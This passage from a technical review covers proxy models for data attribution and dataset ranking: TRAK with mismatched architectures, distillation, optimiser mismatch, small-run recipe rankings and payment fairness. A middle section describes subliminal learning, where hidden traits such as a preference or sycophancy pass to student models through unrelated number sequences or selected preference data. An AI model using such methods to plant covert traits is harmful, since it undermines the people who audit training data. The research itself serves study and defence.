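People outside the company that built a model may have to guess its architecture, and they rarely have its starting weights. Zhang and colleagues tested how much a wrong guess matters by calculating TRAK values on many different proxies, each trained on the same data as the target. They used the LDS to compare these values with 50 retrainings of the target on random halves of the data.

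### Proxies with another architecture

One target was ResNet-9, a small residual network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to tell cats from dogs. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its result to its input. The last column of the table covers proxies that were also trained to match the target's outputs.

| Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS | LDS with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
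| ResNet-9, same design | 1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-9, wider | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-9, narrower | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-9, more blocks | 2.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The plain convolutional network has almost four times as many parameters as TinyResNet but a lower score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy should come from the target's architecture family, and that guessing the remaining details does little harm. But knowing the family is not always enough. ResNet-18 is a residual network about as large as the ResNet-9 with more blocks, yet it scored lower than the plain convolutional network.

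ResNet-18's low score could also come from TRAK. TRAK's values may describe ResNet-18 itself poorly, or they may describe it well while ResNet-18 uses the data differently from ResNet-9. Retraining ResNet-18 on the same subsets and scoring its values against its own outputs would help tell these apart. Logistic regression's score of 0.05 is easier to interpret. TRAK treats every network as a kind of logistic regression, so it should work well on an actual logistic regression, and the score probably reflects a real difference between the models.

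The other two targets were a six-layer Music Transformer, trained on piano performances, and GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles.

| Target | Proxy | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 0.46 |
| | 3 layers | 0.45 |
| | 9 layers | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | Same design | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2 (two-thirds the size) | 0.16 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2 (3% of the size) | 0.10 |

All of these proxies are Transformers, so the experiments don't test a wrong guess about the architecture family. The nine-layer proxy did much worse than the three-layer one, so a larger proxy isn't necessarily safer. TinyStories-GPT2's low score could be due to its pretraining on simple stories as well as its size.

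### Why imitating the target's outputs hardly helps

An outsider who can query the target can train the proxy to give similar answers, a technique called knowledge distillation. Zhang and colleagues trained proxies to minimise

$$\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{proxy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{target}}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss and KL measures how far the proxy's predicted probabilities are from the target's. The temperature $T$, set to 2, evens out both sets of probabilities so that the less likely answers count for more. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.99 for the image proxies and 0.9 for the others.

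Imitation moved the proxies' predictions on test data closer to the target's. But no proxy's LDS changed by more than 0.03, and some scores fell.

A model's predictions show what it learned from its data, but not how it would change if the data were different, which is what attribution estimates. Suppose two models both predict $2x$ for every input $x$. The first is $wx$ with $w = 2$, and the second is $wx + vx^2$ with $w = 2$ and $v = 0$. Each model then takes one small training step of size $\eta$ on an example that raises its output at $x = -1$.

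| Model | After the step | Change in output at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $wx$ | $(2-\eta)x$ | $-2\eta$ |
| $wx + vx^2$ | $(2-\eta)x + \eta x^2$ | $+2\eta$ |

The same training example has opposite effects on the two models, although their predictions were identical everywhere. Distillation copies the outputs of a target that has already been trained on all the data. Those outputs contain little information about what the target would have predicted without a particular example.

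Real networks can also agree on an answer but rely on different data. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) compared the datamodels of two groups of ResNet-9 networks that differed only in learning rate and batch size. Black-and-white training images from other classes influenced predictions for black-and-white dogs only in the group with the lower learning rate. When Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the test images where the two groups usually agreed, they found nearly identical differences in how the networks used the training data.

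### Values from networks that never saw the data

Zhang and colleagues also calculated values on networks with random weights. They used logistic regression and a three-layer perceptron for handwritten digits, and ResNet-9 for cats and dogs. TRAK values from these untrained networks had an LDS clearly above zero and were better than guessing for finding flipped labels. Averaging over more random networks improved the values. Influence functions were also informative, though less so than TRAK.

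This is less surprising for logistic regression. With two classes, the output before conversion to a probability is $w \cdot x$, and its gradient with respect to the weights is the input $x$, whatever the weights are. TRAK therefore starts from the same gradients before and after training. In deeper networks the gradients change, but even with random weights they tend to be similar for inputs that look alike. Images of handwritten digits that look alike usually show the same digit, so this similarity alone could produce useful values. Zhang and colleagues did not test a direct comparison of pixels, so it's unclear whether the untrained networks do better.

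TRAK values from the pretrained GPT-2, which had not seen the fine-tuning data, had a slightly higher LDS (0.18) than values from the fine-tuned model (0.16). Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60% of training texts with the highest values. The two sets of values led to similar losses, both lower than with random values.

The pretrained model's small advantage of 0.021 over the fine-tuned model may be noise. The fine-tuned model's own score differed by 0.008 between this experiment (0.161) and the comparison of architectures (0.169). The pretrained model may also do better because the fine-tuned model has already fitted the training texts, which changes their gradients.

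The two scores may be close because fine-tuning changes the network's gradients only slightly, as the kernel methods assume, so the pretrained and fine-tuned models give similar values. Unlike an untrained network, pretrained GPT-2 has also learned English, and the target started from its exact weights. The result suggests that a developer can skip fine-tuning when calculating values, but not that a model with other starting weights would do as well.

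### Different starting weights

Starting weights can matter more than a network's size. Shah and colleagues compared image classifiers that tell waterbirds from landbirds. The datamodels of a pretrained ResNet-50 were more like those of a pretrained ResNet-18, a much shallower network, than those of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. The networks trained from scratch had learned to associate yellow with landbirds. Adding a yellow patch raised these networks' confidence in "landbird" by up to 12 percentage points, but lowered the pretrained networks' confidence.

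Subliminal learning is a more extreme example. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which a prompt tells a "teacher" language model that it is obsessed with, for example, cats. The teacher then writes something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on these numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although cats never appear in the data. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required the teacher and the student to have the same base model.

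They also gave a theoretical reason, which a short calculation can illustrate. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\delta$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output on some input. The teacher's output on that input has changed by about $g \cdot \delta$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to imitate the new output, its weights change by $\eta\,(g\cdot\delta)\,g$. The inner product of this change with the teacher's is

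$$\eta\,(g\cdot\delta)^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) states more generally that if the student and teacher share starting weights, a small enough imitation step on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss. If the student starts from other weights, its gradients are different, and imitating the numbers is not guaranteed to make it like cats more.

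*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning two models on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model prompted to love cats. The student built on that same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The student built on Llama, a model from another developer, did so in a few percent. Someone using Llama as a proxy for Qwen would wrongly conclude that the number sequences had little to do with the preference for cats. Each setting had only one run, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

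Even two models with the same architecture and pretraining data can respond very differently. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small language models whose pretraining differed in known ways. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than 5% of cases. The last column gives the median rise in the animal's probability among the students that passed this test.

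| How the student's base model differs from the teacher's | Share of students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial random weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

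The first five rows are for Pythia models, and the last pairs Pythia with OLMo, a different model family. Changing only the order of the pretraining data removed most of the effect. Among OLMo models pretrained on different data, sharing the initial random weights gave no advantage. So knowing a model's random seed is a poor substitute for having its pretrained weights.

The effect did not disappear in any row, and in rare cases it was large even when both the starting weights and the data order differed. Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary, and Tang and colleagues show that they are not. However, the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

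Swapping the teacher and the student could also greatly change the strength of transfer, even between models of the same size and architecture. A proxy might therefore be insensitive to data that would strongly affect the target, or the reverse.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines which training data carry a hidden trait when a student model learns from the scores a judge model gives to possible answers. It measured how much a trait in the judge changed each answer's score. These changes had a correlation of at most 0.12 between a judge built on the student's own model and any other judge, including a larger model from the same family. The trait therefore affects the scores of different answers in different models, so attribution values from one model would be a poor guide to which answers affect another.

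### When do hidden effects cross between model families?

Hidden effects transfer between model families more easily when the data are ordinary text. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin. A reader's comment on the post suggests that many models have probably learned real-world associations, such as tweed with the UK, whereas an association between certain numbers and cats may exist only inside one model.

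Experiments with steering vectors support this explanation. A steering vector is added to a model's internal activations to make the model show a certain trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether adding such a vector helped a model predict text written by a model with the same trait. Across ten traits, the vectors helped most reliably with text from the model they came from. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

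People can also hide a trait by selecting existing data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports using a small OLMo model to choose 25,000 pairs of answers from 740,000, with one answer in each pair marked as better. To hide sycophancy, for example, the selection favoured pairs in which telling OLMo to be extremely sycophantic made it lean more towards the answer marked as better. Training on these pairs makes other models more sycophantic too.

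Preferences also transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. But those probabilities include the one for the preferred animal's name, so the signal is less hidden than in a list of numbers. In a related experiment that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names from the training loss left almost no transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

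A proxy from another family is therefore more likely to detect effects that come from the meaning of a text than effects that depend on one model's internal associations. It is most likely to miss an effect when the training data come from a close relative of the target, such as an earlier fine-tuned version of the same base model.

### Assuming the wrong optimiser

Attribution methods that follow a single training run step by step often assume that the optimiser was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Developers of modern models mostly use AdamW instead, which averages recent gradients and divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.

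Switching from SGD to AdamW can reverse the order of two examples. Suppose a network has two weights, and the test loss is equally sensitive to both. Example A has a gradient of 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, while B has gradients of 0 and 0.1. Under SGD, A has ten times the effect of B. If recent gradients were typically 2 for the first weight and 0.05 for the second, AdamW's scaling changes the effects to 0.5 for A and 2 for B.

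Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the resulting error. Under SGD, leaving example $z$ out of step $t$ raises the final loss at a test point by about

$$\eta_t\,\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}^\top \Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_k H_k)\Big]\nabla \ell_z$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_z$, multiplied by the learning rate $\eta_t$, is the example's contribution to that step. Each factor in the product carries the change through one later step, and $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The test gradient converts the final change in the weights into a change in loss. Deng and colleagues derived a corresponding formula for AdamW, which also tracks the optimiser's running averages. They compared the estimates from both formulas with the true effects, which they found by repeating the run without the example in that step.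 The table gives the Spearman correlations between the estimates and the true effects.

| Network | Trained with | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | AdamW | 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Convolutional network, digits | AdamW | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | AdamW | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | AdamW | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
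| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | AdamW | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | AdamW | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Convolutional network, digits | SGD | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The formula for the optimiser used in training was better in every case, and the last row shows that the AdamW formula is not inherently better. Some error remains even with the right formula, because both formulas approximate a curved response with a straight line, which is less accurate when the learning rate is high and many steps remain.

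These results come from applying the wrong formula to the real model's own training run. Training a separate proxy with another optimiser could cause more error, because the proxy's final weights would also differ from the real model's. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated Shapley values by retraining the same architecture with SGD and with Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. The correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.06.

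Ding and colleagues conclude that an example's value depends on the optimiser, but they don't report how well two sets of values from the same optimiser agree. Noise alone could explain their result of 0.06, because the Shapley rankings in *Data Banzhaf* agreed about as poorly between runs that differed only in their random seeds. When Ding and colleagues instead compared the formulas within a single Adam run, the SGD formula correlated at 0.84 with the actual effects of single steps, and the Adam formula at above 0.99.

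The choice of formula can also affect data selection, though sometimes only slightly. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with AdamW and used each formula to choose which examples to keep at every step. When they kept half the examples, the AdamW formula led to a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.89, compared with 2.03 for the SGD formula. When they kept 80% and fine-tuned with LoRA, the perplexities were 1.86 and 1.87.

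## Do small training runs rank whole datasets as large runs do?

Developers often have to choose between whole training sets, which may differ in their sources, filters, deduplication or mixing proportions. A common method is to train a small model on each dataset, then do the full-scale run on the dataset whose small model performed best.

Ranking whole datasets by their utilities $U(D_1), U(D_2), \dots$ takes only one training run per dataset, but it doesn't assign a value to any single document or contributor. An error that all the datasets share doesn't affect the ranking. Two datasets are ranked in the wrong order only if the proxy's error differs between them by more than their true losses do.

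Some methods rely heavily on small-scale rankings. RegMix, for example, trains many tiny models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts their loss, and searches for the best mixture. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) says RegMix's core assumption is "rank invariance", meaning that mixtures keep roughly the same order at larger scale. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that many teams use mid-sized models instead, and that tiny ones tend to become inaccurate when the goals include mathematics and code.

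### When only the scale changes

For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 data recipes. Each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter. The learning rate and batch size depended on the model's size but not on the recipe. The target ranking ordered the recipes by the billion-parameter models' accuracy, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and three random seeds.

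Small models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of the 300 pairs of recipes in the right order, a share called decision accuracy. They got about 60 pairs wrong, but each small run took only about 2% of the target's compute.

Another approach is to train models of several sizes on each recipe, fit a curve to their results and extend it to the target's size. In principle, this can predict that one recipe will overtake another, which a ranking at a single size cannot. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, and none led to better decisions than single-size ranking for the same compute.

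Decision accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark and the score. Scoring small models by the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy gave decision accuracy above 80% on several benchmarks, including two programming tests, with 0.01% of the target model's compute. On two mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

### When each recipe gets its own settings

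The target models in DataDecide used the same settings for every recipe. Since companies tune the final model's settings to the chosen data, Wang, Wu and colleagues define the best recipe as the one with the lowest loss after tuning.

They tested small proxies against this standard in more than 20,000 training runs on 23 recipes:

- ten mixtures of sources from The Pile
- three existing collections of web text: C4, DCLM and RefinedWeb
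- six mixtures of higher- and lower-quality web text
- four versions of DCLM with stricter limits on repetition within documents

The proxies had 70 million to 125 million parameters and came from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT model families. The main targets were GPT2-Large, with 774 million parameters, and Pythia-1B. For each recipe, Wang and colleagues tuned the target over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

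With standard learning rates of 0.0003 or 0.001, the rank correlation between each proxy and GPT2-Large was below 0.75. With learning rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three proxies. If the losses are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs of datasets are in the right order, which is close to the figure from DataDecide. A correlation of 0.92 means that about 88% are.

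A small change in the learning rate could reverse the ranking of two datasets. Wang and colleagues trained GPT2-Small on DCLM and on a more strictly filtered version, which left out documents with many repeated sequences of five to ten words. DCLM gave a lower loss and better benchmark results at the lower of two similar learning rates, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the higher one. Wang and colleagues suggest that DCLM does better at smaller learning rates because its limits on repetition are looser.

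Rankings can also reverse when the learning rate changes but model size doesn't. Among Pythia-1B models trained on the six quality mixtures at a learning rate of 0.003, the one trained on the mixture with 70% higher-quality text looked best. When each mixture was used with its own best learning rate, the 70% mixture's loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50% mixture's.

### What does a wrong ranking cost?

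A wrong order matters little if the recipes are almost equally good. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure top-$k$ decision regret, the loss that a developer could have avoided by choosing the best recipe instead of the best of the proxy's top $k$. If $L(D)$ is the target's loss on recipe $D$ after tuning, and $S_k$ contains the $k$ recipes that the proxy ranks highest, the regret is

$$R_k = \min_{D \in S_k} L(D) - \min_{D} L(D)$$

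where the second minimum covers all the recipes. Suppose the tuned losses are 2.80 for recipe A, 2.82 for B and 3.05 for C, and the proxy ranks them C, B, A. Using the proxy's first choice gives a regret of 0.25. If the developer can afford to train and tune the target on the proxy's top two, the regret falls to 0.02. A proxy with the order B, A, C also has a top-1 regret of 0.02, although its first choice is wrong too.

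In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the regret could exceed 0.25 when the proxies used standard learning rates and $k$ was small. A loss 0.25 higher means the model gives the correct next token about 22% less probability on geometric average. Proxies with tiny learning rates had consistently lower regret.

Regret can also be small when the proxy ranks recipes imperfectly. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares seven fine-tuning recipes on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The recipe ranked first on the smaller model came second on the larger one, where its average benchmark score was only 0.02 points below the best. Another recipe was almost six points behind the leader on the smaller model but only 0.16 points behind on the larger one, so the size of a lead did not carry over.

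### Why the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Wang and colleagues explain the reversals with a single step of gradient descent. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $g$ the gradient of the training loss on a recipe, $v$ the gradient of the validation loss, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. One step changes the validation loss by about

$$-\eta a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}b, \qquad a = v^\top g, \quad b = g^\top H g$$

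The first term is the improvement from moving in a direction that also helps on the validation data. The second is the effect of curvature, which makes a large step less useful or even harmful. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but quarters the second, so only the alignment $a$ matters when the learning rate is tiny.

Suppose recipe A has $a = 1.0$ and $b = 20$, while recipe B has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 10$.

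| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0090 | −0.0075 | A |
| 0.05 | −0.0250 | −0.0275 | B |
| Best for each recipe (0.05 for A, 0.08 for B) | −0.0250 | −0.0320 | B |

The order reverses at a learning rate of $2(1.0 - 0.8)/(20 - 10) = 0.04$. B is also the better recipe after tuning, so ranking at a tiny learning rate picks the wrong recipe here. The expansion explains why rankings can change with the learning rate, but not why the ranking at a tiny rate should match the one after tuning.

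The evidence for that match is mainly empirical. Wang and colleagues added up each recipe's alignment with the validation data over the first 2,000 training steps. At small learning rates, the totals for GPT2-Small and GPT2-Large had a correlation above 0.98. The small model's totals also had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned large model's ranking, even at higher learning rates, where the correlation for the small model's actual loss fell below 0.4. Alignment therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of these recipes.

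### The theorem for random-feature models

Wang and colleagues also prove a result for random-feature models, two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\theta_j\,\sigma(u_j^\top x)$$

The first-layer weights $u_j$ are random and fixed, $\sigma$ is a fixed function, and training adjusts the weights $\theta_j$. Each recipe labels inputs with its own noise-free function. The lowest validation loss a recipe can achieve is that function's loss on the validation data.

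Suppose two recipes have different best achievable losses. If the width $m$ and number of steps $T$ are large enough, the theorem guarantees that the recipes' expected losses after training are in the same order as their best achievable losses, for any learning rate between $c/T$ and a fixed upper limit, where $c$ is a constant.

The proof assumes that both recipes cover the whole input space and that an infinitely wide model can represent their labelling functions exactly. It also assumes that a wide model, trained for a long time and tuned for the validation loss, fits the recipe's labels perfectly.

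The theorem is less relevant to the language-model experiments because its lower limit of $c/T$ ensures that training lasts long enough for the model to get close to the recipe's labelling function. Language models trained with tiny learning rates stop far short of that point, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such rates are too slow for complete training. The theorem also can't rank two recipes whose best achievable losses are equal because they share a labelling function, such as recipes with the same answers but different proportions of each topic.

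### Choosing a tiny learning rate

For language models, Wang and colleagues recommend learning rates of about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, roughly 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They also use the one-step expansion to derive an upper limit on the rate. This limit falls as the alignments of any two recipes get closer, so very similar recipes may need an even smaller rate. But the rate can't be too small, because in 32-bit arithmetic an update below about $10^{-7}$ doesn't change a weight near 1.

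Tiny learning rates also made the rankings less sensitive to random seeds and allowed shorter runs. With Pythia-70M, the rank correlation was above 0.95 after 3,000 of 11,000 steps. An earlier version of the paper, *How to Recommend a Dataset for Model Training Team?*, reports a reliable ranking within a few hundred steps. In the later experiments, the ranking after 1,000 steps was notably worse, apparently because the learning rate was still rising to its planned value. A shorter warm-up largely fixed this.

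Wang and colleagues kept their largest target model to 1 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has, because tuning a target separately for every recipe takes many runs. Every model trained on each document only once, so the experiments don't cover recipes that repeat scarce data.

### When the full run repeats data

Suppose a high-quality collection has 100 million tokens and makes up half of the training mixture. A run on 1 billion tokens goes through the collection five times, but a run on 16 billion goes through it 80 times. Much of the collection's benefit may be gone by then, and the short run does not show this.

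Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, correct for this by shrinking the collection along with the run. In the example, a run on 1 billion tokens would use only 6.25 million tokens from the collection, so it would also repeat them 80 times. They tested this on mixtures of Wikipedia articles and web text. The proxy was a model of the target's size trained on about a sixteenth of the tokens. The table shows how far the best share of web text in the short run was from the best share in the full run.

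| Parameters | Error, ordinary short run | Error, same number of repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 |

For the largest model, the ordinary short run was wrong by 85 percentage points. Matching the repetitions reduced the error to 10 points but made the prediction worse for the smallest model. Extrapolating from ordinary runs of four lengths reduced the largest model's error to about 1 point, but those runs together used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

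### What small models miss about reasoning

Small models can fail as proxies because they can't yet do the task. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, followed models through training on the same data. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the larger models' accuracy rose steadily, while that of a model with 1 billion parameters was noisy and tended to fall. Accuracy counts only final answers, so a model gets no credit for learning some of the steps.

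Their method, rBridge, measures how well the small model predicts a correct line of reasoning:

1. A frontier model writes out its reasoning for each problem.
2. The small model reads this text and predicts each token from the ones before it.
3. The loss on each token gets a weight based on how confident the frontier model was in that token.
4. The weighted losses give the small model's score.

The weights are meant to emphasise essential steps over formatting and style. Suppose an essential token has weight 1 and a stylistic token has weight 0.2. A model trained on recipe X has losses of 1.0 and 3.0 on these tokens, and one trained on recipe Y has losses of 1.4 and 2.0. Y has the lower unweighted total loss (3.4 against 4.0), but X has the lower weighted total (1.6 against 1.8).

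On the DataDecide recipes, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% with proxies of under 100 million parameters. It needed 100 to 733 times less compute than other scores to reach the same accuracy. But this test used only two relatively easy benchmarks, on school science and common sense, because the results of a target with 1.2 billion parameters are too noisy on harder ones such as MATH500.

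For harder tasks, Koh and colleagues compared a 1-billion-parameter proxy with larger target models at 15 points during training. The table gives the average $R^2$ between the proxy's score and the target's performance on six reasoning benchmarks.

| Score for the proxy | Target with 13 billion parameters | Target with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.49 | 0.49 |
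| Loss on the frontier model's reasoning, unweighted | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| rBridge | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the frontier model's reasoning, and the weights add very little. These comparisons also track progress on a single data set. Both models improve with more training, so a high $R^2$ doesn't show that the proxy is useful for choosing between recipes.

In one larger-scale comparison, Koh and colleagues tested two data sets for a 7-billion-parameter model. rBridge identified the better data set on all five benchmarks, and the unweighted loss did so on four. However, one data set was better on four of the five benchmarks, so always choosing it would also have been right on four.

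Newer scores make it possible to choose recipes with even less compute. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested 80 statistics of how models predict expert solutions, such as how often the correct token is among the top five guesses. Their best proxy ranked the DataDecide recipes as accurately as direct benchmark tests did, with about 10,000 times less compute, and it outperformed rBridge. When they used rBridge to rank 18 reasoning models from six families, its average rank correlation with benchmark performance was only 0.33, so a score that works for small models of one design may not work across designs.

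### Why earlier correlations looked higher

Khaddaj and colleagues found generally high correlations between the losses of small and large models, but Wang and colleagues' standard proxies ranked recipes less well than we might expect from those correlations. One reason is that Khaddaj and colleagues compared very different kinds of data, while many of Wang and colleagues' recipes differ only in a filter threshold or the share of one source.

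The effect of such a narrow spread is easy to calculate. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the target's losses across recipes. Suppose the proxy's losses equal the target's plus an unrelated error with standard deviation $s$. The correlation between them is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

The table keeps the proxy's error at $s = 0.04$ and changes only the spread of the recipes. The last column assumes normal distributions.

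| Spread of the target's losses, $\sigma$ | Correlation | $R^2$ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 79% |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 65% |

The proxy is equally accurate in every row, but its $R^2$ falls from 0.99 to 0.20 as the recipes become more alike. A high correlation across very different datasets therefore does little to help a developer choose between two versions of the same web crawl.

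Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a similar pattern in the DataDecide models. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of the small models' scores by the variation between the last few checkpoints of a run. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while the spread alone and the variation alone had little correlation with decision accuracy.

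Tuning also contributes to the difference. Khaddaj and colleagues don't describe tuning their language models separately for each data set. If the small and large models share settings that suit some data sets better than others, both rankings can be biased in the same way, which raises their correlation. Wang and colleagues removed this shared bias by tuning the target models. Lowering the proxy's learning rate then raised the correlation from below 0.75 to above 0.92 on the same 23 recipes, so the lower figure can't be due only to the recipes being similar.

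## When is a proxy good enough, and how can it be checked or corrected?

A proxy that is accurate enough for cleaning a data set can be far too inaccurate for deciding how much to pay the people who supplied the data. The table compares four uses of attribution values.

| Use | What the values must get right | Errors that do little harm | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mislabelled data | Which examples are at the bottom | Wrong sizes, or a wrong order among good examples | Read the lowest-valued examples |
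| Selecting training data | How well the chosen examples work together | Swapping examples that do the same job | Train the target on the chosen set and on random sets of the same size |
| Paying contributors | Each contributor's share of the total | Multiplying all values by the same factor | Estimate the shares with the target itself |
| Explaining or auditing one model | Effects on that particular network | Errors far from the top of the ranking | Repeat the target's run without the top examples |

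### What each use needs

Finding mislabelled data is the least demanding use of a proxy. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) considers a data set in which replacing any bad example with any clean one never lowers the utility. The clean examples then have the highest Shapley values. If this condition holds for both the proxy and the target, they rank the same examples lowest, even if their values differ tenfold in size. A weak proxy may also give low values to rare but correctly labelled examples, but a person who reads the flagged examples can put those back.

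Payments depend on the sizes of the values. Suppose four contributors share $300,000 in proportion to their Shapley values.

| Contributor | Target's value | Correct payment | Proxy's value | Payment from proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | $130,000 | 0.20 | $200,000 |
| B | 0.09 | $90,000 | 0.06 | $60,000 |
| C | 0.05 | $50,000 | 0.03 | $30,000 |
| D | 0.03 | $30,000 | 0.01 | $10,000 |

The ranking is correct, the totals agree, and the Pearson correlation is 0.94. If the target's utilities were exactly the sums of its values, the proxy would also rank all six pairs of contributors correctly and get a perfect LDS. Yet $70,000 goes to the wrong person, and D receives only a third of the correct payment.

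Shapley values are attractive for setting payments partly because contributors whose data always have the same effect get the same value. With a proxy, this is guaranteed only for effects on the proxy. If two hospitals' scans are equally useful to the target model but the proxy handles images from one hospital's scanner badly, the hospitals will get different amounts.

Auditing a harmful or false answer requires values for the particular network that gave it, not an average over retrainings. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the model itself. Its design, PRISM, computes part of each next-word prediction from a small set of learned vectors, called prototypes, that training keeps close to groups of real training examples. An auditor can see which prototypes contributed to a word and look up the nearby training text. In models with up to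 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of ordinary models, and sometimes higher.

This doesn't help with a model already built in the usual way. The prototypes may also account for only part of a prediction, with a remainder term covering the rest. Finding text near an active prototype doesn't show that the answer would change without that text.

### Better values need not select better data

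Exact Shapley values can still select poor data. Wang and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the utility function, no rule based only on these values can predict which of two subsets would train the better model with a better worst-case guarantee than a coin flip. The same is true of leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

The reason is that many different utility functions have the same Shapley values. In Wang and colleagues' example, a validation set has three equal parts. In the first case, each of three contributors has the data for a different part. In the second, contributors 1 and 2 have the data for the same two parts, and contributor 3 has the data for the third.

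| Training data from | Accuracy, no overlap | Accuracy, 1 and 2 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every contributor has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so the values don't show which case applies. A buyer who can afford two contributors may choose any pair in the first case, but should avoid choosing contributors 1 and 2 together in the second.

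Real utility functions are not arbitrary, and for some of them selection by value works perfectly. Suppose that each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and that

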